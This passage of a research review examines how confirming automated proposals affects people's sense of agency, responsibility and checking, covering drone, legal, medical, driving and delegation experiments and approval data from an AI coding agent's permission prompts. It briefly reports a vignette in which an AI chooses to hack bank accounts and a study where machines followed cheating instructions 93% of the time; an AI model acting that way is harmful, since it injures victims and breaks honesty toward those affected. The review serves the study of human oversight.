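People can feel less responsible even when a machine only advises them. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, had military cadets play drone operators on a battlefield. The cadets decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They made these decisions without an AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. Only some of the decisions were morally difficult.

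Cadets reported less responsibility with either AI than without one, so the drop was not limited to the AI that pushed them towards attacking. The AI's input also influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials, so they may have felt less responsible partly because they contributed less, as may also have happened in the flight simulator.

In the study by Salatino and colleagues, cadets' responsibility ratings were lower when they had an AI than when they had none. The study also took an indirect measure of agency, which was higher when a decision was morally difficult than when it was not. Because these results come from different comparisons, they don't support the conclusion that cadets felt the decisions were theirs but disowned them when asked. Nothing here suggests that having an AI raised the indirect measure while lowering the ratings.

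The two measures also concern different things. A cadet who weighs civilian lives before pressing a button has made more of a decision than one who faces an obvious target, and may feel more agency over the result while still thinking that an adviser shares responsibility for it. Alternatively, difficult trials may have held the cadets' attention. This can alter judgements of time, the usual indirect measure of agency in this field, without any change in agency.

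A follow-up, *Split-Second Decisions*, tested cadets and officers on a similar task under high and low time pressure, with AI suggestions that were sometimes obviously wrong. Participants again felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially under high time pressure. But they appeared to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI gave bad advice, which suggests that the drop isn't a fixed effect of involving a machine. People may be willing to share responsibility with an adviser they trust and take it back only when they notice that the adviser is wrong.

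### How readers judge a reviewer who confirms

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) studied how observers assign responsibility. They had 300 adults read about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating information and had a bad outcome. Each person read one of three versions, then rated the human reviewer and the AI on seven-point scales.

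| What the AI and the reviewer did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility | Reviewer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI searched and organised documents, and the reviewer assessed the evidence and made the recommendation | 5.56 | 1.99 | 5.07 |
| The AI made a recommendation, which the reviewer could check, revise or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 | 3.94 |
| The AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.32 |

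The last version is close to pure confirmation. Readers held that reviewer less responsible than the AI, but still rated the reviewer's responsibility near the middle of the scale. About two thirds of the drop in the reviewer's responsibility came between the first two versions, even though the reviewer in the second version could still reject the AI's recommendation. Observers may therefore start to excuse a person as soon as a machine makes the recommendation, while the person can still reject it.

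The experiment can't show whether that is the reason. From one version to the next, the AI did more, and the reviewer had less authority and fewer chances to step in. Any of these changes could have lowered the ratings. To separate their effects, researchers would have to vary them independently, for example by describing an AI that does all the analysis for a reviewer who has the time and authority to overrule it.

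The ratings of control don't settle the matter either. Readers who thought the reviewer had more control tended to assign more responsibility. But the questions about control were about whether the reviewer could inspect, correct or override the AI's work, which the text had just stated. Some of the answers may show only that readers had read carefully.

The responsibility score has a similar weakness because it averages ratings of legal responsibility, accountability, blame, the duty to prevent errors and responsibility for confirming. If a reader thought that a reviewer who only confirmed deserved less blame but had the same duty to prevent errors, the average would hide that difference.

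Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied more precisely what the human had chosen. About 160 people read a story in which an AI hacked bank accounts. In one version, the user told it to make money by hacking. In another, the user asked only for money, and the AI chose the method. In the last, the AI picked both the goal and the method. Participants rated how much each deserved blame, from 0 to 100:

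| What the user chose | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and method | 87 | 47 |
| Goal only | 50 | 74 |
| Neither | 49 | 73 |

The user received much less blame once the AI had chosen the harmful method, and who had chosen the goal made almost no further difference. The waterworks operator falls between the first two users. The software chose the valve, but the operator saw and authorised the choice, whereas the user who asked for money had no chance to approve the hacking.

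Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human carried them out. Participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. So when a person and a machine contribute equally to a harm, observers may still attribute more of it to the person.

### Doctors who follow or overrule a machine

Experiments on medical malpractice resemble real approval more closely, because the doctors in them are accountable for a decision they made after seeing a machine's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American courts usually leave the verdict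 to lay jurors.

Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. A hospital AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated the doctor's decision 5.45 on average if the doctor had accepted the advice and 4.74 if the doctor had rejected it. German physicians' ratings were higher overall, but the difference was similar (6.03 and 5.31). When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the ratings were about the same whether the doctor accepted or rejected it (5.16 and 5.03 among Americans).

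Following the AI was therefore at least as safe for the doctor as overruling it, and safer when its advice was conventional. But every version included an AI, so the results don't show whether a doctor who follows one is judged more favorably than a doctor who decides alone. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, and they might have thought it reasonable while still holding the doctor responsible for the harm.

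Michael Bernstein and colleagues did include a case without AI, in an experiment that Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. More than 1,300 people judged whether a radiologist was liable for missing an abnormality on a scan. In the version about a bleed in the brain, they sided with the patient:

- 56% of the time when there was no AI
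- 50% of the time when the AI had missed the bleed too
- 73% of the time when the AI had found it

The radiologist in the middle case most resembles an approver who accepts a mistaken proposal. Agreeing with the machine seems to have helped this radiologist very little. Each of the five groups had roughly 260 people, so a difference of six percentage points could easily be chance. Contradicting a machine that turned out to be right hurt the radiologist's case far more.

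The AI's agreement gave more protection when the researchers also told participants how often it wrongly cleared a scan, and only a third then sided with the patient. Perhaps this reminded them that even a good reader, human or machine, misses some bleeds. Observers who know how often a machine is wrong may see its agreement differently from those who think it almost never is.

The same team later varied how the radiologist had worked. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The missed bleed and the harm were the same in each version. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 75% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI. The experiment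 can't show whether participants gave credit for the independent opinion or for looking twice.

These results give doctors a reason to defer to AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with AI has become too risky. If a doctor disagrees and is wrong, the AI's result will be used as evidence in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a related concern that doctors will order unnecessary tests to protect themselves.

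Bettelheim also describes work by Johns Hopkins researchers, who note that people consistently see doctors as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think this is because people believe doctors control how the technology is used.

### Drivers of automated cars

Drivers usually fail to stop something the car is doing, whereas approvers authorise an action. Observers' judgements of drivers are still useful because the driver often had little real chance to prevent the crash. TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that Niek Beckers and colleagues found people mainly blamed the driver when a partially automated car crashed, even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash.

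*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study by Zhai and colleagues in which people assigned less responsibility to humans as vehicles became more automated, partly because they thought the humans had less control. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because the driver of a partially automated car may get less blame than the driver of an ordinary one and still get more than anyone else involved.

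In 2025, a real jury in Florida also divided the blame, finding both the driver and Tesla at fault for a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system. Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025) reports that jurors faulted Tesla for not doing enough to prevent drivers from misusing the technology. The verdict shows that jurors may blame the manufacturer as well as the driver, but it can't show how much blame the driver would have received without Autopilot.

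### Where blame goes when a machine cannot take it

Liu and Li's readers could assign as much responsibility to the AI as they liked. A court can't assign any to an AI system, because the system is not a legal person and can't pay compensation. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the AI's share when people can't assign responsibility to it, in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

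Researchers recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors for cases in which generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as data loss. In two cases, each juror assigned percentages of the fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Thirty-six percent of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

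In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it, part of that blame moved to the user or the victim. The range is wide partly because it isn't obvious what should count as moving blame to someone. If a juror spreads the AI's share evenly over everyone else, the user gets more of the fault even though the juror didn't single the user out.

The users in these cases had prompted an AI rather than approved its proposals, so the figures don't apply directly to people who confirm. But they suggest that confirming may protect people less in court than ratings like Liu and Li's imply. When a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, the scholar Madeleine Elish calls them a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

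Observers still assign responsibility when a machine is involved. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of harm in military settings, participants in the United States, Japan and Germany held a team of a human and a robot about as responsible as a team of two humans. The ratings were for the whole team, so they don't show how responsible participants considered the human member.

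### What approvers feel and what observers assign

These ratings come from different tasks and scales, so a 4 from someone whose simulated drone has just crashed can't be compared with a 4 from someone reading about a court case. Still, somewhat different things seem to matter to people who act and to those who judge them.

In the drone task, people felt less responsible for the crash when they had less sense that they had caused it or could have prevented it. Observers seem less willing to hold people less responsible when they have less control. Participants in Beckers and colleagues' study recognized that drivers were less able to avoid a crash, but still blamed mainly the drivers. One likely reason is that observers also consider what a person's job was. Someone who agrees to watch the road or check a machine's proposals takes on a duty, and observers may hold them to it even when the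 machine makes it hard to fulfil. The drone participants were volunteers in a short online task and had no such duty, so a professional approver might feel much more responsible than they did.

People may also play down their part in bad outcomes to protect their self-image, and they can do this by blaming the machine. This could explain part of why they felt less responsible. None of these experiments rules it out, because people either rated themselves only after a crash or knew that lives were at stake. But it is unlikely to fully explain the drone results, because the groups with two and four options could have blamed the AI for removing the others, yet they felt about as responsible as people whose options it had not reduced.

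The waterworks operator could feel either less or more responsible than other people think they are. An operator whose screen has only an "engage" button would probably feel little responsibility for the hospital's loss of water. A jury that can't fault the software, and hears that the operator was there to check its proposals, might assign them much more. If the screen also had a working "reject" button, the operator might feel nearly as responsible as someone who had picked the valve themselves. People who read in the news that the software picked the valve might then think the operator was being too hard on themselves.

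## Does a weaker sense of agency make approvers less careful?

It may, but nobody seems to have shown it in people who approve automated actions. The worry concerns diligence, meaning the checking that approvers do before they confirm and the attention they give to what follows. An operator who hardly feels in control of closing a valve might look less hard at the proposal, and so miss that the valve supplies a hospital. This argument has three links:

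1. Confirming a machine's proposal lowers the sense of agency.
2. A lower sense of agency reduces the effort or attention people put into checking.
3. With less checking, more of the machine's errors take effect.

Self-reports give good reason to think that confirming automated actions lowers people's sense of agency. Less checking also plausibly lets more errors through, if the checks would have caught them. There is much less evidence that a weaker sense of agency makes people put in less effort or pay less attention.

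Pagliari and colleagues suggest that a weaker sense of agency does make approvers less careful, and that this may help explain the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who supervise an automated system are slow to notice faults, understand what the system is doing and take over. They cite research linking the sense of agency to motivation and willingness to make an effort. But the problem has other possible causes, such as falling vigilance, overconfidence in the system and losing track of the situation, and any of these could make people less careful without involving the sense of agency.

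Driving research shows why it is hard to choose between these explanations. Pagliari and colleagues describe one study in which drivers braked more slowly in an emergency when they had been using cruise control. In another, a car successfully reminded people to hold the wheel and watch the road, but they still didn't stop it from hitting an object. Automation made these drivers worse at responding, but we can't tell from these studies whether a weaker sense of agency was the reason.

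Researchers have tested some of the links between confirming a proposal, feeling less agency and taking less care. Experiments with a second player measured felt agency and attention to outcomes, but participants did not confirm proposals. The drone study measured how strongly people with only one option felt they had caused a crash and how quickly they decided, but it gave them no faulty proposal that they could usefully refuse. Tests of how people approve AI agents' requests count the dangerous requests that people approve, but do not measure felt agency.

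### Attention to outcomes when someone else could have acted

*Beyond self-serving bias* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence that people's sense of agency and their attention decline together. Participants took actions with outcomes that varied in how bad they were, sometimes alone and sometimes when another person could have acted instead. They felt less agency over the outcomes when the other person was present, even though it was always obvious who had caused each one.

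Their brains also responded less strongly to the outcomes. The researchers measured feedback-related negativity, a dip in electrical activity about 250 ms after feedback that is worse than expected (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017, *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*). Beyer and colleagues take the smaller dip to mean that participants monitored the outcomes less.

*Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018) reports a follow-up by the same team, with 20 people in a brain scanner. Participants had to stop an inflating balloon before it burst. They lost 1 to 30 points when they stopped it, with smaller losses the longer they waited, and 80 to 99 points if it burst. On half of the trials, they believed that another participant could stop the balloon instead, in which case they would lose nothing. The other participant was actually a computer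 program.

When participants stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control about half a point lower on an eight-point scale if the other player was present. Visual areas of the brain were also less active when the outcome appeared, which the researchers interpret as less visual attention. But frontal areas did not show the reduced monitoring that the researchers had expected.

Feeling less in control did not make participants noticeably worse at the game. When they stopped the balloon themselves, the points they lost did not differ significantly between the two conditions. They stopped about 17 of the 30 balloons when the other player was present and 20 when alone. But the other player stopped about seven more, so six burst instead of ten. Leaving some balloons to the other player was therefore a good strategy rather than a sign of carelessness.

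It is also unclear whether the weaker sense of agency caused the drop in attention. In Beyer and colleagues' own model, thinking about what the other player might do makes it harder to decide when to act, and this difficulty reduces both felt agency and monitoring. If that is right, raising people's sense of agency by some other means might not improve their attention. The model may not apply to the waterworks operator, who does not need to guess whether the software will act, because it waits for approval.

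These brain responses come after an outcome, but an approver's most useful check comes before it. A weaker response could still cause harm later if it meant operators learned less from a bad closure and approved the next one just as readily. To test this, researchers would have to study what people do after a bad outcome as well as how their brains respond.

#### A robot as the second player

In *ERP markers of action planning and outcome monitoring in human–robot interaction*, Hinz, Ciardo and Wykowska (2021) replaced the human player with a small robot called Cozmo and analysed data from 27 people. Their results only partly agree with Beyer and colleagues'. An early brain response to seeing the outcome, which reflects visual attention, was about a third smaller when the robot could also act. The next response was larger with the robot, although the researchers had predicted it would be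 smaller.

Feedback-related negativity was about the same on average with and without the robot. Larger losses produced a bigger dip when participants played alone and a smaller one when the robot was there, which suggests that they monitored large losses less. But when the researchers measured the dip from the peak just before it, in an analysis they had not planned, it was larger with the robot. Participants also rated how much control they felt, but the researchers did not report analysing these ratings, so we can't tell from the paper whether people who felt less in control paid less attention.

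*Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* reports a similar pattern in groups. As group size increased, participants felt less responsible, and their brains responded less to the outcome about 200 ms after it appeared. If each person in a larger group also had less influence on the result, paying less attention to it would be reasonable.

### Noticing a machine's errors

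An approver has to catch a machine's errors, so it matters whether people monitor those errors as closely as their own. In *Brain computer interface to distinguish between self and other related errors*, Dimova-Edeleva, Ehrlich and Cheng (2022) had 11 people and a computer program share control of an object that had to be moved along a marked path. Sometimes the object moved in a different direction from the one the participant had pressed. At other times, the program moved it off the path while the participant watched. The computer was at fault in both cases, but participants' brains responded more strongly when the wrong move followed their own keypress.

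Like approvers, the participants pressed a key, but they had chosen a direction and then saw the object go somewhere else. If the waterworks software proposes closing the wrong valve and then closes it, the operator sees the expected result and learns of the mistake only when the hospital calls. Brain responses of this kind may help approvers notice when a machine fails to do what it proposed, but they can't be expected to reveal that the proposal itself was wrong.

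People may also monitor a machine less persistently than they monitor another person. Pfister, Weller and Kunde (2020) compared a human partner's errors with physically identical machine malfunctions and found that the human errors led to more sustained monitoring, measured by how much people slowed down after something unexpected happened. *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents* (2025) reports that when people played melodies with a human or a computer, having a shared goal increased the monitoring of both partners' errors. An operator who thinks of keeping the city's water running as a joint task may therefore watch the software more closely than one who thinks of it as the software's job. These experiments varied the partner and the goal, so they don't establish that felt agency explains the differences in monitoring.

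### Faster decisions with only one option

In the drone study by Faas and colleagues, people who could choose only one action decided faster than those with two, four or six, and saved more drones in the first nine flights. They also felt less responsible after the final crash. The data don't support the conclusion that they felt less involved and stopped checking, or that checking was unnecessary.

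The approvers' higher accuracy does not show that they took more care, because pressing the only working button saved the drone on all nine of those flights, even if they had ignored the video. They could fail only by rejecting that action or running out of time.

Their speed does not show that they were careless either. They had no alternatives to compare, so even a careful participant would have needed less time. Timing also started only when the actions appeared, about ten seconds after the alarm, so participants could have worked out what to do beforehand.

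Some evidence suggests that people with one option were still judging the proposals. They rejected the available action in 22 of about 700 decisions, while each of the other groups made between 6 and 11 rejections. Every rejection on the first nine flights was a mistake, but someone who approved automatically would not have made it. Participants also explained each decision afterwards, and Faas and colleagues conclude from these explanations that they stayed engaged. But having to give reasons every time probably helped keep them engaged, and operators who approve proposals all day rarely have to do so.

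The experiment could measure care only if the AI sometimes left participants with only a harmful action, and rejecting it would save the drone. Participants who looked at the video would then do better than those who just pressed the button.

### Dishonesty when people delegate to AI

People may also take less moral care over what a machine does for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when they delegate to a machine. In the basic task, participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and reported them. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying.

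About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they told a machine exactly which number to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. This fell to about 50% when they chose examples for the machine to learn from, and to about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The pattern was much the same whether participants had to delegate or could choose to.

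Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. A vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without spelling it out. The figure for the dial needs some caution, because only one of its seven settings asked for complete accuracy. Someone who picked at random would have looked honest one time in seven, or 14%. But the results held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of counting honest choices.

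Someone who delegates gives an instruction first and may never learn how the machine carries it out, whereas an approver sees a particular action before allowing it. An operator who reads "close valve 12" has less room for self-deception than someone who turns a dial towards profit. In this respect, approving is closer to telling the machine exactly what to report, the form of delegation that reduced honesty the least. Cheating also differs from carelessness, because a cheat knows what is wrong and wants it to happen, while a careless approver fails to check whether anything is wrong.

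People who carried out the instructions were in some ways closer to approvers. Köbis and colleagues recruited other participants to report die rolls on someone else's behalf and paid them to follow their instructions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, only 42% complied with requests to cheat fully, compared with 93% of the machines. So acting on somebody else's plan doesn't always make people indifferent to what they are doing, even when refusing costs them money. However, these participants could see at once that the request was dishonest, while an approver often has to look for the problem.

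#### Using a machine to feel less responsible

Causation can also run the other way, when people involve a machine because they want to feel less responsible. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and another person. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT in the decision, although this made the experiment take much longer, and they gave the other person significantly less.

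Participants who thought the AI bore more responsibility were more likely to involve it. So were people who generally care more about others, perhaps because they would have felt worse about keeping the money on their own. The researchers also ran a version with an ordinary computer program to separate the effect of the AI's apparent responsibility from the effect of the procedure itself.

Participants chose whether to involve the AI, so the lower gifts from those who did don't show that the AI made them less generous. Some may have involved it because they already planned to keep more money. The same problem could arise at the waterworks if operators could choose between picking valves and approving the software's proposals. If those who approved proposals felt less responsible and checked less, approving might be the cause, or operators who wanted less responsibility might have chosen to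 approve.

### Accountability and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separate it into two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on bad advice, such as when an operator approves the wrong valve. They make an error of omission, which involves no approval, when they do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an operator might miss a surge because the software proposed nothing.

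In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This is evidence that people check more when they expect to answer for mistakes, but it doesn't show that their sense of agency affects how carefully they check.

How carefully people check proposals also depends on what they are accountable for. An operator whose manager counts only how many proposals they process has a reason to check less, however strongly they feel that the actions are their own.

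Kahn and colleagues more recently tested 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants first identified a target, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm more closely matched how reliable it was.

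The cadets expect to use such systems when lives are at stake, so they may feel more accountable for mistakes. But they also receive training in AI and military decision-making, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove which difference matters. Participants also formed their own opinion before they saw any advice, which an approver may never do. The results may therefore underestimate how readily people accept a proposal when it is the first thing they see.

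Kahn and colleagues also point out that distrusting a machine can be deadly. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. Careful approvers can tell good proposals from bad ones. An approval rate can't measure that ability, so an approver who overrules more proposals isn't necessarily more careful.

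### How often people approve AI agents' requests

AI coding agents now produce approval data on a very large scale. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, can ask users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic cited the figure in its case for letting software screen the commands instead.

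An approval rate of 97% could come from either careful checking or rubber-stamping. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 30 and approve the other 970. A reviewer who refused 30 requests at random would have the same 97% approval rate but let about 29 of the harmful ones through. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

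Counting how many dangerous requests people catch is much more informative. The software vendor Hyrax describes an Anthropic test in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. This is strong evidence that people often approve commands they shouldn't, at least under the conditions of the test.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as they went on, falling from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen at least 50 requests. One explanation is that people gradually pay less attention to the requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". But after 50 requests, most of them presumably harmless, the testers may also have concluded that the next one was probably safe. A falling sense of agency would produce the same decline,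 and we can't tell these explanations apart from these figures.

Users respond very differently to plans in Claude Code, rejecting 39% of them according to Hyrax. The company infers that developers read plans carefully and approve individual requests by reflex. That may be true, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan. A plan can be safe and still not be what they want, whereas a command that follows from a plan they have already accepted is much more likely to suit them. We therefore can't tell from the two rejection rates alone how carefully people read plans or individual requests.

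People can also supervise an agent without approving each request. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the figure at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from about 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users tend to interrupt when something looks unusual. They seem to have moved some of their checking from before each action to while the agent works. This is sensible if they can undo mistakes, but not if a mistake would cut off a hospital's water.

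### When is checking worth the effort?

A simple calculation shows why it is so hard to tell a weak sense of agency from well-earned trust. Suppose that approvers weigh the benefit of checking a proposal against the effort. They will check when

p × q × r × L > c

where

- p is the chance that the proposal is wrong
- q is the chance that checking would reveal the error
- r is the share of the loss that the approver feels as their own
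- L is the size of the loss
- c is the cost of checking, in the same units as the loss.

A person's sense of agency could affect r, though only loosely, because people who don't feel they caused a loss may care less about it. A weaker sense of agency could also raise c by making the same check feel more tiring, if Pagliari and colleagues are right that it makes people less willing to make an effort.

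Three imaginary operators all have q = 0.6, L = 100 and c = 1, and all know the true chance of error. The last column leaves out r, so it shows whether a check is worth making when the whole loss counts, including the part that falls on other people.

| Operator | p | r | Benefit the operator feels (p × q × r × L) | Does the operator check? | Full benefit (p × q × L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels the whole loss | 0.02 | 1 | 1.2 | Yes | 1.2 |
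| Feels half of the loss | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6 | No | 1.2 |
| Has more reliable software | 0.01 | 1 | 0.6 | No | 0.6 |

Halving either r or p reduces the benefit that the operator feels to 0.6, below the cost of 1, so the operator stops checking. The two cases would look the same to someone watching the control room, but the operator who feels half of the loss is skipping checks that are worth making, while the operator with more reliable software is right not to check. An operator who wrongly believes the software has become more reliable also stops checking too soon, but because of misplaced trust, not a weak sense of agency.

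This confusion is likely in practice because automation often changes several of these quantities together. Designers tend to let a machine choose the action once it chooses well, so people may start confirming its choices just as p falls. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The formula predicts this if a good record lowers people's estimate of p, even if their sense of agency stays the same.

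In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who rely on automation for long periods lose some of the abilities they need to oversee it. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. This loss of skill would lower q, because someone out of practice is less likely to find an error when they check. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents produce more information than people can easily review, which raises c. Approvers could therefore check less for reasons unrelated to their sense of agency.

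The calculation also suggests that a weaker sense of agency matters most when checking is only just worthwhile. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the benefit of checking to the operator who feels half of it would be 6, still well above the cost. So an operator who knew that a hospital might lose its water would check even with a fairly weak sense of agency. But if the screen didn't show which buildings the valve supplied, q would be close to zero, and even an operator who felt fully in control would gain little by checking.

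Real approvers don't do these sums, and after hundreds of approvals they may press the button without considering whether to check. The formula is still useful for deciding what to hold constant in an experiment.

### An experiment that could separate agency from trust

Suppose researchers built a simulated waterworks in which half of the participants picked which valve to shut and the others confirmed the software's pick. In both groups, the software would set how long the valve stayed shut, and would sometimes set a harmful duration. Participants could open a panel to check the duration, at a small cost to their earnings, and could cancel the command if it was wrong. The groups would differ in who chose the valve, but not in how likely the duration was to be wrong, how clearly the panel showed it, or how much a missed error cost them.

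The researchers would also vary the error rate, for example between 1% and 2%, and tell participants what it was. Participants would estimate the rate during the task, because people don't always believe what researchers tell them. Participants would also answer separate questions about how much control and how much responsibility they felt.

If trust alone determines how much people check, both groups should open the panel equally often when they estimate the same error rate. If agency also matters, people who only confirmed the valve should open the panel less often at the same estimate, report less control, and let more harmful durations through. This one experiment would test all three links.

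Even then, choosing a valve might affect checking by making people more alert rather than by making them feel more in control. A further condition could let approvers choose their own "engage" key, since a similarly inconsequential choice of key made people feel more in control in Chen and Zhang's balloon task. If these approvers also checked more, it would be much harder to explain the difference by anything other than felt agency.

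The experiment would need many participants because errors would be rare. At an error rate of 2%, someone who handled 100 proposals would see only about two harmful durations. Researchers would need about 390 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50% in the share of errors caught. That means nearly 200 people per group, and probably more, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next.

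## Can approval steps be designed to strengthen the sense of agency?

Approval steps can probably be designed to strengthen the sense of agency, but the evidence comes from a handful of laboratory tasks, and hardly any of it concerns people who could refuse a finished proposal. Advance notice, confidence displays and explanations have each made people feel more in control in at least one experiment. But a design can do that without giving people more power over the outcome, so a stronger sense of agency does not by itself show that an approval step has improved.

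### Telling people what the system will do

People who supervise an automated system often can't tell what it is about to do, which may be one reason they feel little control over it. *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with an aircraft supervision task in which, to address this, a message told participants what the system would do next. In one version of the display, which Pagliari and colleagues reproduce, the word "AVOID" appeared with an arrow, and a mark on a large white circle showed the direction the system had selected.

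Le Goff and colleagues found that the messages made people more accepting of the system and improved performance. According to Pagliari and colleagues, the messages also strengthened participants' sense of control because they conveyed what the system was trying to do, not just how it would move.

An approval step already gives this kind of notice. The waterworks operator reads which valve the software proposes to close before pressing "engage". In the flight simulator, participants who confirmed a heading could also see what it was, but they still gave lower ratings than those who chose the heading, so notice of the action alone doesn't make up for losing the choice. Notice may help more when it covers details the proposal leaves out, such as how long the valve will stay shut and what the software will do if the surge continues.

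Making approvers more willing to accept proposals is also a doubtful benefit. A utility wants its operators to accept good proposals and refuse bad ones, so a message that made them more willing to accept both would defeat the purpose of asking them.

### Showing how confident the system is

In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), Vantrepotte and colleagues tested whether people feel more agency when a system displays its confidence in its choice. Participants had to avoid an obstacle, sometimes choosing the direction freely and sometimes having to follow the system's choice. When the system displayed its confidence, participants felt a stronger sense of agency, were more confident in the decision and performed better. They also preferred the system that displayed it.

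But participants also felt more agency when the system made the choice than when they made it themselves, the reverse of the flight simulator result. The researchers think this is because the system spared them the mental work of deciding. The study therefore shows that the confidence display can raise felt agency. Because having a choice imposed on them caused participants no loss of agency, it doesn't show that the display can restore what people lose by confirming automated actions.

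According to a follow-up paper by the same team, participants also reported putting less effort into the task when they could see the system's confidence. This could be sensible, since they knew when the system was likely to be right. It could equally mean that an approver would feel more in control while checking less.

#### The follow-up

In a follow-up study, *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) analysed data from 34 people who each completed 432 trials. Participants watched a cloud of dots drift left or right among other dots that moved at random, then pressed an arrow key to avoid it. They chose the key on free trials, but on the others they had to press the one the computer had selected, much like an operator whose screen has only an "engage" button. On half of the trials, the screen also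 showed the system's confidence in each direction, from 0 to 100.

A sound followed the keypress, and participants estimated the delay as 250, 750 or 1,250 ms. The researchers did not ask them how much agency they felt, partly because answering could influence their later ratings of the system. The table gives participants' average estimation errors. The first row's figures come directly from the paper. The second row's are calculated from the paper's overall averages, which is possible because every condition had the same number of trials.

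| | Participant chose | System chose |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence shown | −121 ms | −156 ms |
| Confidence shown | −153 ms | −147 ms |

Showing the system's confidence increased binding, which may measure the sense of agency, by about 32 ms when people made their own choice. When people had to accept the system's choice, the condition closest to confirming an automated action, binding was 9 ms lower with the confidence shown, a difference that could easily be chance. Vantrepotte and colleagues conclude that explaining a system's decisions benefits the sense of agency, but their results show no sign of that benefit in this second condition.

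Binding was also strongest with the least reliable of three systems (−159 ms, compared with −127 ms for the most reliable). The researchers had predicted this because they thought that people make more mental effort when they can't rely on the machine, and that binding reflects this effort. If they are right, binding is a poor target for designers, because they could increase it by making the software worse.

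On free trials, participants chose correctly 82.2% of the time with the confidence display and 78.8% without it. The improvement was significant only with the most reliable system, which was right more often than the participants were. Without the display, participants had no help on free trials. So people did better when they had good advice and could choose whether to follow it.

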